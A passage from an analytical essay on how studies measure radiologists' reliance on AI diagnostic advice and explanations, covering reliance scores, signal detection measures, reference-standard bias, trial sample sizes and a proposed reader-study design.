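*Calibrating Reliance*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference on artificial intelligence, combines these patterns into one score. Its simulations cover six settings: knee MRI, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy. Everyone gave a first diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. The researchers describe each case with three digits, for the first diagnosis, the advice and the final diagnosis, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. So N011 is the number of cases in which a reader corrected a wrong first diagnosis after right advice. The score is

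appropriate reliance = (N011 + N101 + N001 + N000↓ + N111↑) / N

N is the total number of cases. The arrows show which way the reader's confidence had to move for a case to count, up when everything was right (111) and down when everything was wrong (000).

According to the abstract, AI advice raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, but the pooled estimate in the results is 3.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1). The pooled score for appropriate reliance was 28%, ranging from 17% for heart tracings to 39% for spinal X-rays.

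The score doesn't show that doctors misused the advice in most cases. Suppose a radiologist and the software are both right on 75 of 100 cases, and she handles the other 25 perfectly. If her confidence rises in only 20 of the 75, she scores 45%, even though all 100 of her final diagnoses are right. A reader who starts a case at the top of the confidence scale can't earn the point for increased confidence. The score also gives credit for a wrong diagnosis if the reader became less sure of it.

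The same paper has a simpler and more informative figure, which is how often participants kept their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed with them. They did so 72% of the time overall, and the 12 radiologists in the knee study did so 87% of the time. However, those radiologists made up only about 4% of the participants, and the pooled figures don't separate advice with an explanation from advice without one.

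### The error rate changes the result

Even a good measure such as overall accuracy depends on how often the experimenter makes the advice wrong, because it averages accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice, weighted by how often each occurs, as in the mammogram experiment. The table calculates this average from Prinster and colleagues' figures for boxes (92.8% with right advice and 23.6% with wrong advice) and typical examples (85.3% and 26.1%).

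| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with typical examples | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40.9% | 40.9% | 0 |
| 50% | 58.2% | 55.7% | 2.5 |
| 75% (as planned) | 75.5% | 70.5% | 5.0 |
| 95% | 89.3% | 82.3% | 7.0 |

On these figures, boxes lower overall accuracy only if less than 25% of the advice is right, and no hospital would buy a tool that inaccurate. But the figure for wrong advice is imprecise, and the data are consistent with boxes lowering accuracy on wrong advice by 11 points. In that case, boxes would lower overall accuracy whenever less than about 59% of the advice was right.

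For other explanations, the error rate researchers choose for the AI can reverse the result. The explanation given to the invented radiologist from earlier makes her warier, so she follows 75% of right advice instead of 90%, and 25% of wrong advice instead of 40%. Suppose she finds the right answer whenever she rejects wrong advice. If 30% of the advice is right, the explanation raises her accuracy from 69% to 75%. If 80% is right, it lowers her accuracy from 84% to 75%. Researchers who tested her on mostly wrong advice would recommend the explanation, but it would make her less accurate in a hospital where the tool is usually right.

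Researchers should report radiologists' accuracy separately for cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. A hospital can then estimate overall accuracy using its own tool's error rate. The estimate will be approximate, because radiologists who see many mistakes may become suspicious of the tool, which would change their accuracy in both kinds of case.

### Following more flags or judging better

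Sensitivity can also rise without any improvement in judgement. Signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions about uncertain evidence, separately measures how well people distinguish two kinds of case and how readily they say yes. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* explains the usual model. Each patient raises some level of suspicion in the doctor. That level is higher on average when the disease is present, but the levels for sick and healthy patients overlap. The doctor acts when her suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion, which works like the cut-off on a network's score.

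*Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* gives the formulas for mammogram readers:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(sensitivity) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the radiologist discriminates better, and a lower c means the radiologist is more willing to call an image abnormal. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which has a different meaning in medicine.

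The table shows two ways an explanation could raise sensitivity from 80% to 88%. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 80% | 90% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Flag with an explanation that makes readers follow more flags | 88% | 82% | 2.09 | −0.13 |
| Flag with an explanation that helps readers judge | 88% | 90% | 2.46 | 0.05 |

In the middle row, radiologists detect more disease but are no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. If half the patients in the study have the disease, accuracy is 85% with or without that explanation. In a screening programme where eight women in 1,000 have cancer, the same change would lead radiologists to find about 0.6 more cancers and raise about 79 more false alarms per 1,000 women. Some programmes might accept that trade-off, but they could get the same result without an explanation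 by telling radiologists to recall more women.

Software prompts can cause this sort of shift. *The message matters* reports a set of experiments in which participants searched for rare cancers. They raised more false alarms when a prompt indicated cancer. It made no clear difference whether the prompt described the cancer as present or only likely.

However, a higher d′ doesn't always mean that readers have become better at spotting cancers themselves. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that d′ was highest with correct prompts, lower with no prompts and lowest with incorrect ones. A correct prompt reveals part of the answer, so even someone who obeyed every prompt would have a high d′ on those cases.

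The formula also assumes that radiologists' suspicion varies as much among sick patients as among healthy ones. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes what can happen when such an assumption is untrue: airport screeners told to flag more bags had a lower d′, but measures that allow for unequal variation did not change significantly. Researchers can avoid the assumption by asking radiologists for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and plotting the full ROC curve.

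The same reasoning applies to advice if right advice is treated as the disease and following it as saying yes. If, as assumed earlier, every misdiagnosis in Prinster and colleagues' experiment was the one the tool suggested, physicians followed right advice more often than wrong advice by 11 percentage points with typical examples and 16 points with boxes. Boxes may therefore have improved judgement a little as well as making advice more persuasive, but a rough 95% confidence interval for the 5-point improvement runs from −4 to 14 points.

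### Order, repetition and the wrong comparison

A study can use good measures and still credit the explanation with an effect that something else caused. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest benefits of heatmaps. Three radiologists read 912 lung CT images without Grad-CAM heatmaps, then read the same images with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about 25%.

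The radiologists were reading the same images for the second time, which could have made them faster and more accurate. The article does not mention a gap between the readings or a group that saw the heatmaps first. It also does not mention a condition in which radiologists saw the network's answer without a heatmap, so any gain may have come from the answer rather than the heatmap.

The 912 test images came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each, so the sample is also smaller than it looks. A rise of 3.2 points is about 29 images per radiologist, and a radiologist could gain all of that by changing their mind about one patient. The network misclassified only seven of the images, so a radiologist who copied every answer would have scored above 99%. With so few errors, the study can hardly test whether heatmaps help radiologists reject wrong advice.

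Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, avoided most of these problems. Twelve radiologists assessed 240 knee MRI scans in random order, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The advice came before the radiologist's own diagnosis on half of the scans and after it on the other half. In each half, 60 scans had advice with a Grad-CAM heatmap and 60 had advice alone. In this study and a similar one on heart tracings, the researchers found that explanations could have no effect on accuracy or even reduce it, which they call the "white-box paradox".

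The researchers also found that readers were more accurate when they saw the advice before giving an answer. This makes it harder to measure how often readers switch answers, because asking for a first answer may change how they use the advice.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students assess knee X-rays for arthritis, once with AI and once without, in random order and 28 days apart. In the AI session, students listed what they saw and gave a first answer before the advice appeared. Those first answers were right 60.4% of the time, the same as in the session without AI. This provides some reassurance that the extra steps didn't change how well the students read the X-rays, although they could still have made the students more attached to their first answers.

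### Disease rates and the reading room

The high disease rates in reader studies can shift the criterion, because people tend to be more reluctant to call an image abnormal when disease is rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes laboratory attempts to correct this reluctance, mostly with baggage X-rays. Most of the attempts failed, but a short period of practice with many targets and full feedback seemed to help.

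An inflated disease rate among the test cases can't by itself create a difference between two groups reading the same cases, because the rate is the same for both. It can still change the size of a difference caused by explanations. A heatmap that makes readers slightly more suspicious will alter many decisions if they are often close to calling an image abnormal, and few if they start out expecting every image to be normal. The share of the AI's wrong flags that radiologists follow in a laboratory is therefore a poor estimate of the share they would follow in screening.

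Radiologists may also behave differently in a reader study because nobody is waiting for the report and no patient suffers from a mistake. They usually know it is a test, so they may inspect a heatmap that they would ignore on a busy afternoon. But they may also accept advice that they would check more carefully for a real patient. In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they thought the AI's result would be deleted from the record, so even a small change in the imagined consequences can matter.

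### When the answer key favours the AI

All of these measures depend on a reference diagnosis, which the AI can also influence. Experts on a panel who see the software's output may side with it on borderline cases. Doctors may biopsy only the spots it flags, leaving the cancers it misses unrecorded. If a panel changes its verdict on ten borderline cases out of 100 to match the AI, a radiologist who follows the AI on those ten gains 10 percentage points of measured accuracy without reading the scans any better.

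Baltay and colleagues show how much the choice of reference can matter. They trained their AI on labels from a public archive and first scored the students against the same archive's labels. By that standard, AI raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. The researchers then had one radiologist and two residents grade the X-rays without seeing the AI's output or the original labels. This panel judged 23 of the 50 X-rays too ambiguous to grade. On the other 27, accuracy was 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it, and the main analysis found no significant difference.

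Measured over-reliance fell from 15.6% of readings to 7.8%. About half of this fall came from leaving out the ambiguous X-rays and the rest from the new labels.

Baltay and colleagues don't show that the archive's labels were wrong. The panel members often disagreed with one another, and the smaller set had so few normal knees that plain accuracy is hard to interpret. Averaging sensitivity and specificity instead gives 76.4% without AI and 81.0% with it, a gain about as large as the original. The AI didn't influence the labels in this study, because the labels came first. But much of its apparent benefit came from ambiguous X-rays, where it moved students towards the archive's answer. An explanation could seem helpful for the same reason, if it persuaded radiologists to accept the AI's answer on cases that nobody can settle.

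### Why live trials rarely test explanations

A trial in real practice would avoid the artificial setting, but screening finds too few cancers to make one practical. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates in the two groups. In the MASAI trial, detection was 5.0 per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it. Detecting that difference takes about 45,000 women per group, and MASAI had roughly 53,000.

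Suppose a heatmap adds a fifth as much as the AI did, raising detection from 6.4 to 6.7 per 1,000. Then

n = 7.85 × (0.00636 + 0.00666) / 0.0003² ≈ 1.1 million

so the trial would need more than two million women. Analysing only the flagged examinations barely helps. If the software flags a tenth of them and those contain all the detected cancers, the trial needs about 107,000 flagged examinations per group, and finding that many still means screening over a million women for each.

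### A feasible design

A reader study could test the same heatmap with 60 radiologists and 160 chest X-rays. Each radiologist would read every X-ray once, in four blocks of 40, and decide whether to order a CT scan for a possible nodule. The flags would be the same in every block, but they would appear alone in one, with the genuine heatmap in another, with a plain circle at the heatmap's brightest point in a third, and with a sham patch in the fourth.

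The researchers would randomise the order of the blocks and rotate the X-rays across conditions, so that a different group of 15 radiologists saw each flagged X-ray in each condition. No radiologist would see the same X-ray twice, so the study would need no washout period between blocks, and memory of an earlier reading could not inflate the results for the heatmap.

| Type of case | Per block | In total |
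|---|---|---|
| Nodule, correctly flagged | 14 | 56 |
| No nodule, wrongly flagged | 8 | 32 |
| No nodule, correctly left unflagged | 16 | 64 |
| Nodule missed by the software | 2 | 8 |

The software would be right on 75% of the cases, which is worse than a hospital should accept but not so bad that radiologists would stop relying on it. The study should use real errors from a large archive, along with the heatmaps the software produced for those cases. Altering correct advice would bring back the mismatch between advice and heatmap that makes the altered-mammogram experiment hard to interpret. Follow-up CT scans or biopsies should determine the correct answers, and where experts have to decide, they shouldn't see the software's output.

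The two main outcomes would be how often radiologists order a CT scan after a wrong flag and how often they order one after a right flag. The main test, chosen in advance, would compare the genuine heatmap with the flag alone. With 60 radiologists, each condition would have 480 readings of wrong flags. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of wrong flags that radiologists follow takes about 350 independent readings per condition, so the extra readings allow for some correlation between readings by the same person. Detecting a fall of only 5 points would take about 180 radiologists.

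For a random half of the cases, radiologists would also give a first answer before the flag appeared. The researchers could then measure how often radiologists changed their answer after seeing it, and check whether giving a first answer affects the result. Radiologists would give a suspicion score from 0 to 100 with every final answer so that the researchers could draw ROC curves.

After each block, radiologists would rate their trust in the tool and estimate how many of its 22 flags were right. Comparing the estimate with the true number, 14, shows whether their trust is too high or too low, which a rating from 1 to 5 can't show. They shouldn't learn the correct answers until the end of the study.

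The main analysis would use a model of whether a radiologist follows a flag:

log odds of following = a + b × heatmap + c × right + d × (heatmap × right) + reader + case

"Heatmap" is 1 when the genuine heatmap accompanies the flag and 0 when the flag appears alone, and "right" is 1 when the flag is correct. The last two terms allow for some radiologists following more flags than others and some X-rays being more misleading. The heatmap's effect on whether radiologists follow a flag is b when the flag is wrong and b + d when it is right. If b is positive and d is near zero, the heatmap makes all flags more persuasive. If b is negative and b + d is positive, it helps radiologists reject wrong flags and accept right ones. If both are negative, it makes them warier of all flags.

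*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It separates what people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from what they lose by failing to tell cases apart. Applying this to CT decisions requires assigning a value to each outcome, since a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary scan. Researchers should choose those values before seeing the data.

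Researchers could also test whether the radiologists whose trust rose most were those who improved most. This test would be exploratory, because eight wrong flags per condition give only a rough idea of how any one radiologist changed.

A hospital could then check the result in live practice by showing the heatmap on a random half of flagged examinations. It would find too few cancers to compare detection rates, but it could compare how long radiologists spend on each flag and how often they dismiss it. About 4,400 flagged examinations per group would be enough to detect a change in the dismissal rate from 50% to 47%.
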